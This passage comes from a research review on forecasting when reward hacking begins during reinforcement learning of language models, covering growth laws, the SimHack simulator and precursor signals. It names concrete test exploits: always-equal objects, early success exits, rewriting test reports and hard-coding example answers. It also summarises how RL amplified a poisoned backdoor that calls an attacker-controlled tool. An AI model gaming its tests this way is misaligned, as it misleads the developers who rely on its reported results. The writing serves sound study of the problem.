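The starting shares are also uncertain. Prime Intellect gives no sample size, but the shares match 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 stories out of 640, and "whisper" matches 535 out of 640. These matches suggest a sample of 640 stories, which is also five batches of 128. If so, the starting share for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.004% to 0.87%, overlapping the intervals for "copper" and "ocean".

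The constant-rate law doesn't fit the result even with this much uncertainty. With a starting share of 0.004%, it predicts onset for "Tuesday" near step 44, but the word was still at 47.7% at step 100. The square-root and proportional laws can both fit the result with a starting share inside the interval, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Prime Intellect doesn't say whether its algorithm divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which would help determine which law to expect.

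The words differ in more than rarity. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-colored leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote, and nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20 points. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may therefore reflect how much else had to change.

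Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit whose probability is above zero. The experiment supports this down to roughly 0.2%. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found a similar effect for a behaviour planted through poisoned training examples. The models had learned to call an outside tool controlled by an attacker. Because the tool could always return the right answer, calling it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. On the kind of inputs used in training, the attack succeeded in 0% to 0.2% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 40% to 98% afterward. Because these measurements were taken only before and after training, they show that rare behaviours can become common but not what law their growth follows.

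### Chance discovery and lock-in

The growth laws describe averages, but training can reinforce an exploit directly only after the model has sampled it. In the one-in-a-million example, the log-odds rose steadily over 60 steps in which the model was expected to produce about one exploit. Something else would have to cause that early growth, such as training on similar behaviour in other tasks.

Without such help, the model has to find the exploit by luck. If one rollout in a million contains the exploit and each step samples 256 rollouts, the average wait is about 3,900 steps. The first exploit has a 5% chance of coming within 200 steps and a 5% chance of taking more than 11,700. No measurement of the model's average behaviour could narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the sampling. For exploits this rare, the skeptics are right that discovery is sudden, even if growth after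 it is smooth.

Luck can also decide which behaviour wins. The research group Geodesic studied this with a toy model that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward r. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂ and the average reward is J, policy gradient widens the gap between their scores at a rate proportional to

(p₁ − p₂)(r − J)

The more likely action therefore becomes even more likely, although the other is just as good. When the two start out equal and the model learns from random samples, a few lucky samples early on can start the same process. Geodesic's simulated runs ended further apart with small batches and a high learning rate, because each lucky sample then had more influence.

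*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much runs can differ with a real language model. The experiment had two versions, with 60 runs in total. Within each version, every run started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts in the same order. All 60 models ended up somewhat different, with one praising the universe and another writing strings of hyphenated words. The models determined their own rewards, so a change in behaviour could also change what training rewarded. Ordinary runs with a fixed reward should vary less.

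Lock-in limits what a developer can learn from one pilot. If two exploits are equally rewarding, the model may settle on one in the pilot and the other in the full run. Repeating the pilot with different random seeds would show how often this happens, at least for exploits common enough to appear in most pilots.

### When the honest task stops competing

Geodesic also modelled a choice between honest work, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, and an exploit that always succeeds. In this model, each behaviour's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Honest work can therefore grow faster at first, even though the exploit earns more reward.

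Suppose the model works honestly in 10% of rollouts, exploits in 1% and fails in the rest. Honest work earns a reward of 0.80, an exploit earns 1 and a failure earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.09. The honest score rises in proportion to 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.09), or 0.071, and the exploit's score in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − 0.09), or 0.009, so the honest score rises almost eight times as fast.

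Now suppose training has raised honest work to 99%, with the exploit still at 1%. The average reward is 0.802, slightly above the reward for honest work, so the honest score begins to fall while the exploit's score keeps rising. In the version of Geodesic's model without random sampling, the exploit always dominates eventually. With sampling, some runs learned the exploit early even from starting points that would otherwise have led to honest work first.

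In this run, the exploit stays rare while the model learns the task, then grows once honest progress ends. A pilot run that covered only the period of honest learning would give a poor estimate of the exploit's later growth.

Prime Intellect's second set of experiments supports this account. The researchers asked the same small Llama model to write short texts under a list of formatting rules, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". They varied how the visible score depended on the rules:

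| Visible score | How it changed in training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The planted word spread sooner when the visible task was out of reach or already solved, and later when the model could still improve at it. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is large, but the difference between 51 and 58 could easily be chance. In a separate experiment, a run with no added instructions took 64 steps, apparently under the same settings as the run that took 58.

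Dividing by the group's standard deviation could produce this pattern. Suppose the planted word adds 0.1 to the reward and appears in 1% of rollouts. If every rollout gets the same visible score, the word accounts for all the variation in reward, and a rollout containing it scores about ten standard deviations above the average. If visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same rollout gains only about half a standard deviation from the word, so the push toward the word is about 20 times weaker.

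An exploit's growth could therefore switch from one law to another within a run. While honest scores vary widely, the exploit's log-odds would rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p). Once those scores stop varying, growth could move toward the square-root law and speed up without any change in the exploit or its reward.

Attempts to block an exploit can have the same effect. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which appears in the planted word "silver", and the word spread more readily. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule made the visible score harder to raise and left the planted word as the easier way to gain reward.

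The researchers also measured how much the planted reward varied within groups, and found that this variance peaked within two steps of onset. This follows largely from arithmetic, because the variance of a yes-or-no trait with frequency p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. The peak confirms onset but gives little advance notice of it.

### What drives a behaviour's rate

The growth laws all assume something about how strongly training favours an exploit at each hack rate. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation that needs no such assumption. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

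Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the change in probability. It is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term reflects changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text alone, since a program that rigs its tests does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents them.

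This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. For an exploit, s is 1 if the answer exploits the reward and 0 otherwise. If a training step multiplies the probability of exploits by w₁ on average and that of other answers by w₀, the log-odds rise by

ln(w₁/w₀)

If exploits make up 1% of answers and become 10% more likely, the hack rate rises to 1.1%, other answers become about 0.1% less likely, and the log-odds rise by about 0.096. The constant-rate law amounts to assuming that w₁/w₀ stays the same as the exploit spreads.

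The equation also explains how training can spread a trait that the reward does not measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt suggesting an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every hint, including wrong ones. Wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training if the hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time.

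Adding up the covariances over 100 steps reproduced the final change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint fully determines the answer. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The equation's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured step-to-step changes.

Calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so these are not forecasts. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting, and say that forecasting would also need a rule for how the covariance changes over time. Each growth law is a simple rule of this kind. Soubki and colleagues' second experiment shows why such a rule is hard to find. Features that correlated with higher reward at the start generally became stronger, but most of the change happened within the first three to five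 steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The initial correlation indicated the direction of the change but not its size or duration.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations of why the trait spread.

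*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, the variety of training tasks. A rollout can use either reasoning about how to obtain reward or task-specific skills. Reasoning about reward becomes more common where it earns more reward, and some of that increase carries over to other tasks. If task-specific skills carry over less, adding environments gives reasoning about reward a growing advantage. In the simulations, a tendency that started rarer could take over if training included enough different environments, although the post cautions against taking the model's details seriously.

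This kind of transfer could explain the early growth that chance discovery does not, since a model may become more likely to use an exploit on one task because it has practiced something similar on others. Transfer also makes a narrow pilot less reliable. If the pilot uses ten kinds of task and the full run uses a thousand, an exploit could start at the same probability in both but grow much faster in the full run.

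## The case for simulating the training process

The growth laws treat an exploit as one behaviour with a fixed advantage over the rest. In a real run that advantage changes as the model gets better at honest work, and exploiting one task can make the model more likely to exploit another. A forecaster can try to include these effects by simulating the run. The simulation starts from how often the model behaves in each way on each task, draws a batch of imaginary rollouts, estimates how training on that batch would change the model's behaviour, and repeats. This predicts the hack rate without extending a curve.

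The simulation needs this detail because the reward function alone does not determine which behaviours spread. Soubki and colleagues ran a toy experiment with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Under the same reward function, an unrewarded trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

### How SimHack works

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, for coding tasks in which a model can supply its own test function. For each of 992 programming problems, SimHack stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, an exploit, or something else, such as a wrong answer or a program that does not compile. It contains no language model and generates no programs. To estimate the starting probabilities, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from the model before reinforcement learning.

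A simulated training step usually goes like this:

1. The recipe's task order determines which 16 problems come up.
2. For each problem, SimHack draws 16 rollouts at random, using the stored probabilities.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It uses the correct and exploiting rollouts to update the probabilities for all 992 problems, including those outside the batch.

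The updates act on two numbers per problem, an offset c for correct answers and an offset h for exploits. Both start at zero. If the starting probabilities are p_c for correct answers, p_h for exploits and p_o for everything else, the current probability of an exploit is

p_h·e^h / (p_c·e^c + p_h·e^h + p_o)

Suppose the model initially solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and exploits it in 0.1%. If training raises the exploit offset h to 5 and leaves the honest offset c at zero, the exploit rate becomes 13%. If training also raises c to 3, the exploit rate is 3%. On a harder problem, where honest success starts at 1%, the same two offsets give an exploit rate of 11%. Learning to solve problems honestly therefore reduces exploits most on problems the model can already partly solve.

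Leaving out some smoothing over time, each step changes an offset by

learning rate × (A × current offset + b)

The additive term b is the change that comes directly from the latest batch. The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens the change that training has already made. Both depend on which behaviours appeared in the batch and which problems they appeared on.

A separate influence for every pair of problems and behaviours would require about 3.9 million numbers each for A and b. SimHack instead gives each behaviour on each problem two short lists of numbers for each term. The outgoing list describes how strongly it affects other problems, and the incoming list describes how strongly other problems affect it. To calculate the influence of one problem on another, SimHack multiplies the first problem's outgoing list by the second's incoming list, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

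Deng and colleagues fitted these lists to complete records of real runs, called reference runs. At each step they gave SimHack the rollouts that the real model had produced and adjusted the lists so that the predicted probabilities matched the recorded behaviour. In a forecast, SimHack has to use its own imaginary rollouts, so an early error can affect everything after it. The researchers ran 100 simulations of each recipe to get a distribution of onset steps. An exploit has an effect only if SimHack draws it, so the simulations include both lucky early discoveries and long waits.

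The starting probabilities are least reliable for rare exploits. If the model exploits a problem in 0.05% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that 1,024 answers will include no exploit. Deng and colleagues replace such zeros with a small positive number, so the starting probabilities for these problems are partly an assumption.

### Forecasting a larger model from a smaller one

The dataset has 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It covers 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours to collect. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was the missing test function. In the other 20, the model was instructed to write minimal code that passed the examples shown, so it could earn full reward by writing the example answers into its program.

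For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe. They then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model, which they had also run ten times each. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

The table gives the error in the median onset and a score for the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. Lower scores are better. A forecast of the 20th percentile scores 8% if it is 10% too late and 2% if it is 10% too early.

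| Recipe for the larger model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Early-onset score, SimHack | Early-onset score, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Another random task order | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Most-exploited tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Most-exploited tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 14.9% | 27.6% |
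| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better. The correlation between the predicted and observed order of median onsets was 0.85, against 0.67 for the five real runs.

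The zeros for the lower learning rate suggest that none of those ten runs reached onset. A censored run's last step counts as its onset, so ten runs that all ended without onset would give the same median in every split. Ten runs would otherwise be very unlikely to agree exactly. SimHack would then have correctly predicted that exploitation would not take over before the run ended, but this recipe could not be used to measure how accurately SimHack predicts when onset occurs. Without the recipe, the average error is about 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. If the recipe ranked last in every comparison, removing it also lowers the rank correlations, to about 0.78 and 0.50 respectively.

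SimHack's lead over real runs is less surprising than it looks, because the real-run forecast was a median of five runs, which is noisy, and the researchers scored it against another median of five. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, a forecaster who knew each recipe's true median would have an error of about 19%, compared with 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack's error was lower still, but with seven recipes the difference could be luck.

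For early onsets, SimHack had almost no advantage. Its average score was 7.9%, against 8.3% for the real runs, and with 32 rollouts per task it did nearly four times worse. The early runs matter more than the median to a developer who wants to stop safely before exploitation takes over.

The test also leaves out an obvious baseline. A developer could run all eight recipes on the smaller model and assume that the larger one would reach onset at the same step for each recipe, or at least that the order of onset across recipes would be the same. This would take more compute than fitting SimHack to one recipe, but without the comparison it is hard to know how much the simulation adds to an ordinary small-model pilot.

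### Were the reference runs cut short?

SimHack forecasts a run that has not started, which is harder in one way than extending a pilot but easier in another, because the forecaster has whole runs to learn from. Deng and colleagues do not state whether the ten reference runs reached onset, but they don't describe stopping them early either. The smaller model's runs with this loophole averaged about 239 steps, longer than the larger model's 193. If the reference runs did reach onset, SimHack was fitted to examples of the event it had to forecast, and its success is not evidence that a developer can forecast onset from runs that stopped before any exploit had spread.

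That would be a much harder test. Suppose exploits start at 0.1% of rollouts and the developer has ten pilots of 40 steps. If the rate had not yet changed, the pilots would contain roughly 100 exploits spread over 992 problems. Most problems would have no example from which to estimate how an exploit there affects the other problems.

The target runs also used the same problems, loophole and exploit detector as the reference runs. SimHack's lists of influences are specific to individual problems, so it has no list for a problem outside the set. For the example-based loophole, the researchers refitted SimHack, using five runs of the smaller model to forecast five runs of the larger one.

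How much compute the method saves depends on how many recipes the developer wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. The simulations need only an ordinary processor, but the starting probabilities require about a million answers from the larger model, roughly 20 times as many as it produces in a run of average length. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, but this step could still take more than the reference runs, and Deng and colleagues give no figure for it. The saving is therefore clearest for a developer choosing among dozens of recipes with the same starting model.

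### How far repeated runs differ

The five-run errors also measure how much onset varies between runs of the same recipe. Two sets of five runs had medians about 9% apart when the easiest tasks came first and 45% apart when the most-exploited tasks came last. Single runs vary more than medians: if onsets are roughly normal, the average difference of 26.9% between medians of five implies that a single run typically lands about 35% away from its recipe's true median. A developer usually makes the expensive run only once, so even a perfect forecast of the median could easily miss that run's onset by a third.

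The differences can be even larger for a rare behaviour, because runs of the same recipe may learn it either fully or not at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a text game where the player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool works four times in five, but in one game in twenty it never works and the player needs another. After two failures, switching tools is the better choice.

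The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million games, which let them control how often the models had seen a player switch tools in time, and then applied GRPO. Switching tools is a legitimate solution rather than an exploit, but forecasting it is a similar problem because switching is a rare behaviour that earns more reward than the usual one. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some. Runs with the same settings could end in either of the two larger groups.

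One number, calculated before training, predicted the chance of success. A group of rollouts can teach the model to switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. If one attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over every group in the planned run gives the expected number of successful groups. About one run in ten learned to switch when the expected number was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80. The forecast is therefore a probability that the behaviour will take hold during the run. Once the researchers have fitted this relationship, they can make the forecast without a reference run.

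The experiment also included a case in which a short pilot with the standard budget would have misled a developer. When only one of 232 decisions in the training games was a timely switch, no run with that budget learned to switch in time, and training made switching even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups, and a relationship fitted to several recipes did not hold for recipes outside their range. The count also assumes that the model's chance of success stays at its starting value, so it missed some of the effect of practice. With the same number of groups of four, the model learned to switch in 6 of 10 runs when it saw each problem once, and in all 10 when it saw each problem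 32 times. SimHack updates the probabilities during the run, so it could in principle include this effect.

### Starting rate, instructions and rollouts

The starting hack rate did not determine onset in Deng and colleagues' runs. The same starting model reached a hack rate of 50% at very different times under different training recipes.

The wording of the instructions can also change when onset occurs. When Prime Intellect told its 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, the planted word "silver" reached 50% at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The same instruction moved onset from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals may have made the word more likely. When the models were told they could optimize for any scoring pattern, the smaller one reached onset earlier, at step 51, but the larger one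 had not reached it by step 100. These seem to be single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, a developer who used the smaller model as a pilot would have expected this permission to speed up exploitation in the larger one.

Onset came earlier with more rollouts per task in Deng and colleagues' experiments. In the text game, by contrast, runs with larger groups were less likely to learn the rare behaviour. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, compared with 3 of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

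The two experiments held different things constant. Deng and colleagues kept 16 tasks per step, so raising the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 64 quadrupled the total. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups. The formula for successful groups gives both results:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | 16 groups of 16 | 16 groups of 64 | 4 groups of 64 |
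|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 successful groups per step | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 3% | 6.2 successful groups per step | 13.7 | 3.4 |

Quadrupling the rollouts increases the number of successful groups in both rows. Putting the same number of rollouts into larger groups makes almost no difference while successes are very rare, but it reduces the number of successful groups once several successes occur in the same group. In the text game, successes clustered because the new tool worked only in some games. A developer can't conclude from either experiment that larger groups are generally safer or more dangerous without specifying how the total number of rollouts changes.

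### Choosing the order of the tasks

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose a task order. They designed several orders to delay exploitation and trained on the four that looked best in simulation. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders: one random, one with the easiest tasks first, and two sorted by how often the starting model exploited each task. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

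Exploitation began earlier when easy tasks came first, a common choice in training, than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks for the end of the run, when few correct answers compete with an exploit. The example of the two offsets shows the same effect.

The delay is large, but it is unclear how much of it came from the simulator. The researchers had already designed the candidate orders to delay exploitation. They do not report training on the candidates that SimHack ranked poorly, which would have shown whether its choice was better than picking four at random. The average for the ordinary orders also includes the easy-first order, so the improvement over a random order alone may be smaller.

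A later onset is useful only if the model keeps learning the real task until then. Before onset, training in the four chosen orders produced correct, exploit-free programs a relative 4.7% more often than training in the ordinary orders. If the ordinary rate were 50%, for example, the chosen orders would raise it to about 52%. The developer would therefore get nearly twice as many steps before exploitation took over, but only a small increase in how often the model solved the task without exploits.

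SimHack's additive term can also help a developer find the tasks whose exploits do the most harm on other tasks. Deng and colleagues ranked the problems that had the example-based loophole by this influence. The highest-ranked problem asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and one rollout returned the correct answers for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other. Programs like this were much rarer than honest attempts that happened to pass only the examples, but they eventually became the dominant behaviour, so ranking tasks by the most common failure would have directed a developer to the wrong ones. The researchers do not describe removing the highest-ranked problems and training again, so the ranking is a reason to inspect those tasks, but it has not been shown that removing them delays onset.

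### One equation for hundreds of runs

Reflection used a much simpler model of training while developing Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters. Its equation is a version of the proportional growth law, which follows one behaviour at a time and has no separate probabilities for each task. If a share p of rollouts show the behaviour, its log-odds rise with each batch by about

2k · g · p(1 − p)

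Here g is the behaviour's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of the reward within a group, and k is a learning constant for the recipe. A behaviour grows if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and stays the same if g is close to zero. Reflection measured p and g before reinforcement learning, using a few dozen groups of scored rollouts. It estimated k from one completed run and used that value for other runs.

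In a version of the equation for the reward itself, the average reward rises with each batch by k times the standard deviation of rewards within a group of answers to the same task. It therefore stops rising once all answers within each group get the same score.

Reflection compared this forecast with a simpler one based on pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. That share is a rough ceiling on what training can achieve by making existing successes more common. Over 318 runs, the equation's predicted gains in the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the real gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling. The equation therefore accounted for about 62% of the variation in gains and the ceiling for about 21%. The correlation would be the same if every prediction were doubled, so it does not show that the predicted sizes were right.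 But the equation predicted this well across so many runs with a single constant, which is good evidence that much of training's effect on the average reward can be predicted from the starting model.

A gain in reward can come from honest work or from exploitation, so this result alone does not help predict when exploitation will begin. The equation for behaviours is more relevant because, with the same constant and only measurements from before training, it correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and changes to the reward. Its examples are mostly stylistic, such as templated answers and unnecessary formatting, and it reports no prediction of when any of them would begin.

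Such habits are easier to forecast than a rare exploit because they are already common enough to measure. In 40 groups of 16 rollouts, a habit that appears in 10% of answers would turn up about 64 times, enough to estimate its reward advantage. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of answers would have a 53% chance of not turning up at all, in which case the developer would have no value of g to put into the equation.

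The equation also keeps g constant, which is reasonable for a formatting habit but not for an exploit whose advantage depends on honest progress. SimHack recalculates the comparison at every step, but it requires many more measurements, from ten complete runs and a million starting answers.

An equation that models one behaviour at a time would miss transfer between tasks unless the developer already knew to include it. Reflection saw such transfer when it trained Beam. Some of the training tasks required Beam to ask a simulated user for missing information, and after training on them it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations as well. Reflection noticed the habit after it had appeared and added penalties that reduced it.

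## The case for measuring precursors

Simulations and growth equations start from how often the model already exploits its reward, so they have little data to use while exploits are too rare to appear in a sample. Supporters of measuring precursors look for earlier changes. A model might learn what its tests check before it uses that knowledge, or its exploit rate might climb while exploits are still too rare to count. If a developer could measure either change in a short run, they would not need a warning from the reward curve.

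### What a coding model learned before it exploited its tests

Beigi and colleagues did most of their experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model, which they trained with GRPO on 3,200 competitive programming problems. The incomplete tests that served as the reward had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests checked its answers, or alter the test report to show a pass. The model saw only the problem statement, so it had to find the loopholes itself. Golechha and colleagues used the same three loopholes.

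The researchers tracked three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how it could pass while being wrong. They measured each in three ways:

- **Reading the reasoning.** Two other language models read what the trained model wrote while solving a problem, and scored the evidence for each ability from 0 to 5.
- **Asking directly.** The researchers showed the trained model a finished program and asked one question about each ability, without revealing any test results. The same two judges scored the answers. They used the same programs throughout training, so a change in the scores reflected a change in the model.
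- **Looking inside the network.** They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answered those questions. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones. This gave a direction, and they measured how far each saved copy of the model had moved along it.

The judges agreed with each other on 94% of labels and with human annotators on 92%. The table shows the order of events, based on the scores from direct questions.

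| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | The score for judging correctness passes 0.25 |
| 47 | The score for predicting what the tests accept passes 0.25 |
| About 100 | The gold pass rate peaks at 49% |
| 103 | The score for explaining exploits passes 0.25 |
| 124 | A score combining all three abilities passes 0.35 |
| 164 | The hack rate has reached 25% at two evaluations in a row |

The combined score gives about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking, but that is 24 steps too late for a developer who wants to stop at the gold peak. The score for explaining exploits passes its threshold at about the time of the peak. Only the other two scores rise well before it. They measure whether the model can tell if its programs are correct and what the tests accept, and these abilities would also be useful to a model that never exploited anything.

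The score for judging correctness is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. The judges score how clear and specific the model's verdict is, so a confident wrong verdict can score highly. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model, in its reasoning, still treated 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions and acknowledged only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged 74% as wrong.

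When questioned directly, the model showed an understanding of exploits, but about a third of that understanding was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. A developer who read only the reasoning would therefore have underestimated what the model knew.

### How much warning the combined score gives

The combined score is the share of known exploits for which the model's answers get at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when this score was 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35 and about 20 at 0.55.

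Such a score is useful only if it adds information beyond the current hack rate, which is easier to measure for a known exploit. Beigi and colleagues therefore took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by both measures. The table shows the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now 5% to 15% | Hack rate now 15% to 30% |
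|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high score that were exploiting in fewer than 5% of rollouts went on to exploit more than checkpoints with a low score that were already exploiting in 15% to 30%. The difference is larger in log-odds, where going from below 5% to 37% in 20 steps takes a rise of at least 0.12 per step, and going from 20% to 25% over the same number of steps takes about 0.014. The score therefore seems to indicate how fast the exploit is growing, which a developer could otherwise learn only by sampling very many rollouts.

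This is the best evidence for the method, but it comes from the runs the researchers were trying to explain. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report the same order of events for nearby values. A developer would have to fix the threshold in advance and apply it to new runs. The 200 checkpoints provide far fewer than 200 independent tests, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are very similar. Checkpoints with high scores also usually come later in training, so the step number alone might predict part of the pattern.

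The researchers ran a harder test by changing the reward partway through training. At step 180, they made three copies of the model and continued training each with only one of the three loopholes open, a different one for each copy. Each copy became better at explaining its remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that exploit more. These leads are shorter than 40 steps, but the model was already exploiting its tests when the reward changed.

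In another copy, they replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the proxy 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. This roughly fits the relationship between score and delay in the original run, but the remaining exploits could also explain the faster return, because the log-odds must rise by 2.4 to get from 3% to 25%, compared with 12.7 to get there from one in a million.

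During those 80 steps, a developer relying on the score would have expected an outbreak, but none occurred. The score was also 0.73 at the end of a run in which the researchers had closed all three loopholes. It measures whether the model can recognize and explain an exploit, and a model can have that ability without using it. An instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters reached the highest score among the smaller models, 0.82, but exploited its tests less often than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. A more capable model might be able to explain all three loopholes before training started, so its score would be high at step 0 regardless of when exploitation began.

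### What a truncated run could have measured

A developer can ask any saved copy of a model the direct questions, including one from a short pilot. But the combined score requires a set of programs that exploit the reward, so the developer must already know some exploits. A developer who knows them could also close the loopholes or search the rollouts for exploits. The score is most useful when closing a loophole is impractical, or as a check on whether the model is starting to understand weaknesses of that kind.

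Another problem with the activation measurements is that a run stopped before sustained hacking began could not have supplied the three directions. Beigi and colleagues calculated them from the model at step 200, 36 steps after sustained hacking began, because high-scoring and low-scoring answers were both plentiful by then. A developer might take the directions from an earlier complete run of the same starting model, but would then already know when exploitation began in that run.

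A developer who did not measure the activations would lose little warning, because they passed their thresholds at steps 22, 43 and 96, only four to seven steps before the scores from direct questions did. The activations are more useful as evidence about causes. When the researchers removed all three directions from the activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61% to 59%. But many of the exploits became ordinary failures rather than honest solutions.

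The size of the pilot model matters too. Under the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters finished with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. A 7-billion-parameter model finished with 0.62 and 48%, and a 14-billion-parameter model with 0.78 and 65%. A developer who used the smallest model as a pilot would have seen little of the precursor or the reward hacking that appeared in the larger models.

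### Signals that need no examples of exploits

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found an activation direction that a developer could calculate before any exploit appeared. They had language models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, then subtracted the average activations for the good outcomes from those for the bad ones. None of the stories involved cheating. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In attempts that ended in cheating, the component of the model's activations along the "going badly" direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of their overall size during the ten turns beforehand. In the other attempts, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

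The direction also affected behaviour. Subtracting a moderate amount of it from the activations cut the model's cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as contradictory, but it tried honest fixes for longer.

No fixed threshold for this signal reliably warns of cheating. In 73% of attempts without cheating, the signal at some point reached the level at which the model began to cheat in other attempts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was as high in honest failures as in attempts that exploited a loophole. The signal gives warning within a single attempt by a model that has finished training, so to use it to predict onset, a developer would need evidence that its average level rises over training steps before exploits become common.

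*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tracks through training how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one behaviour and the users or developers preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was favouring that preference over the users' or developers'. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

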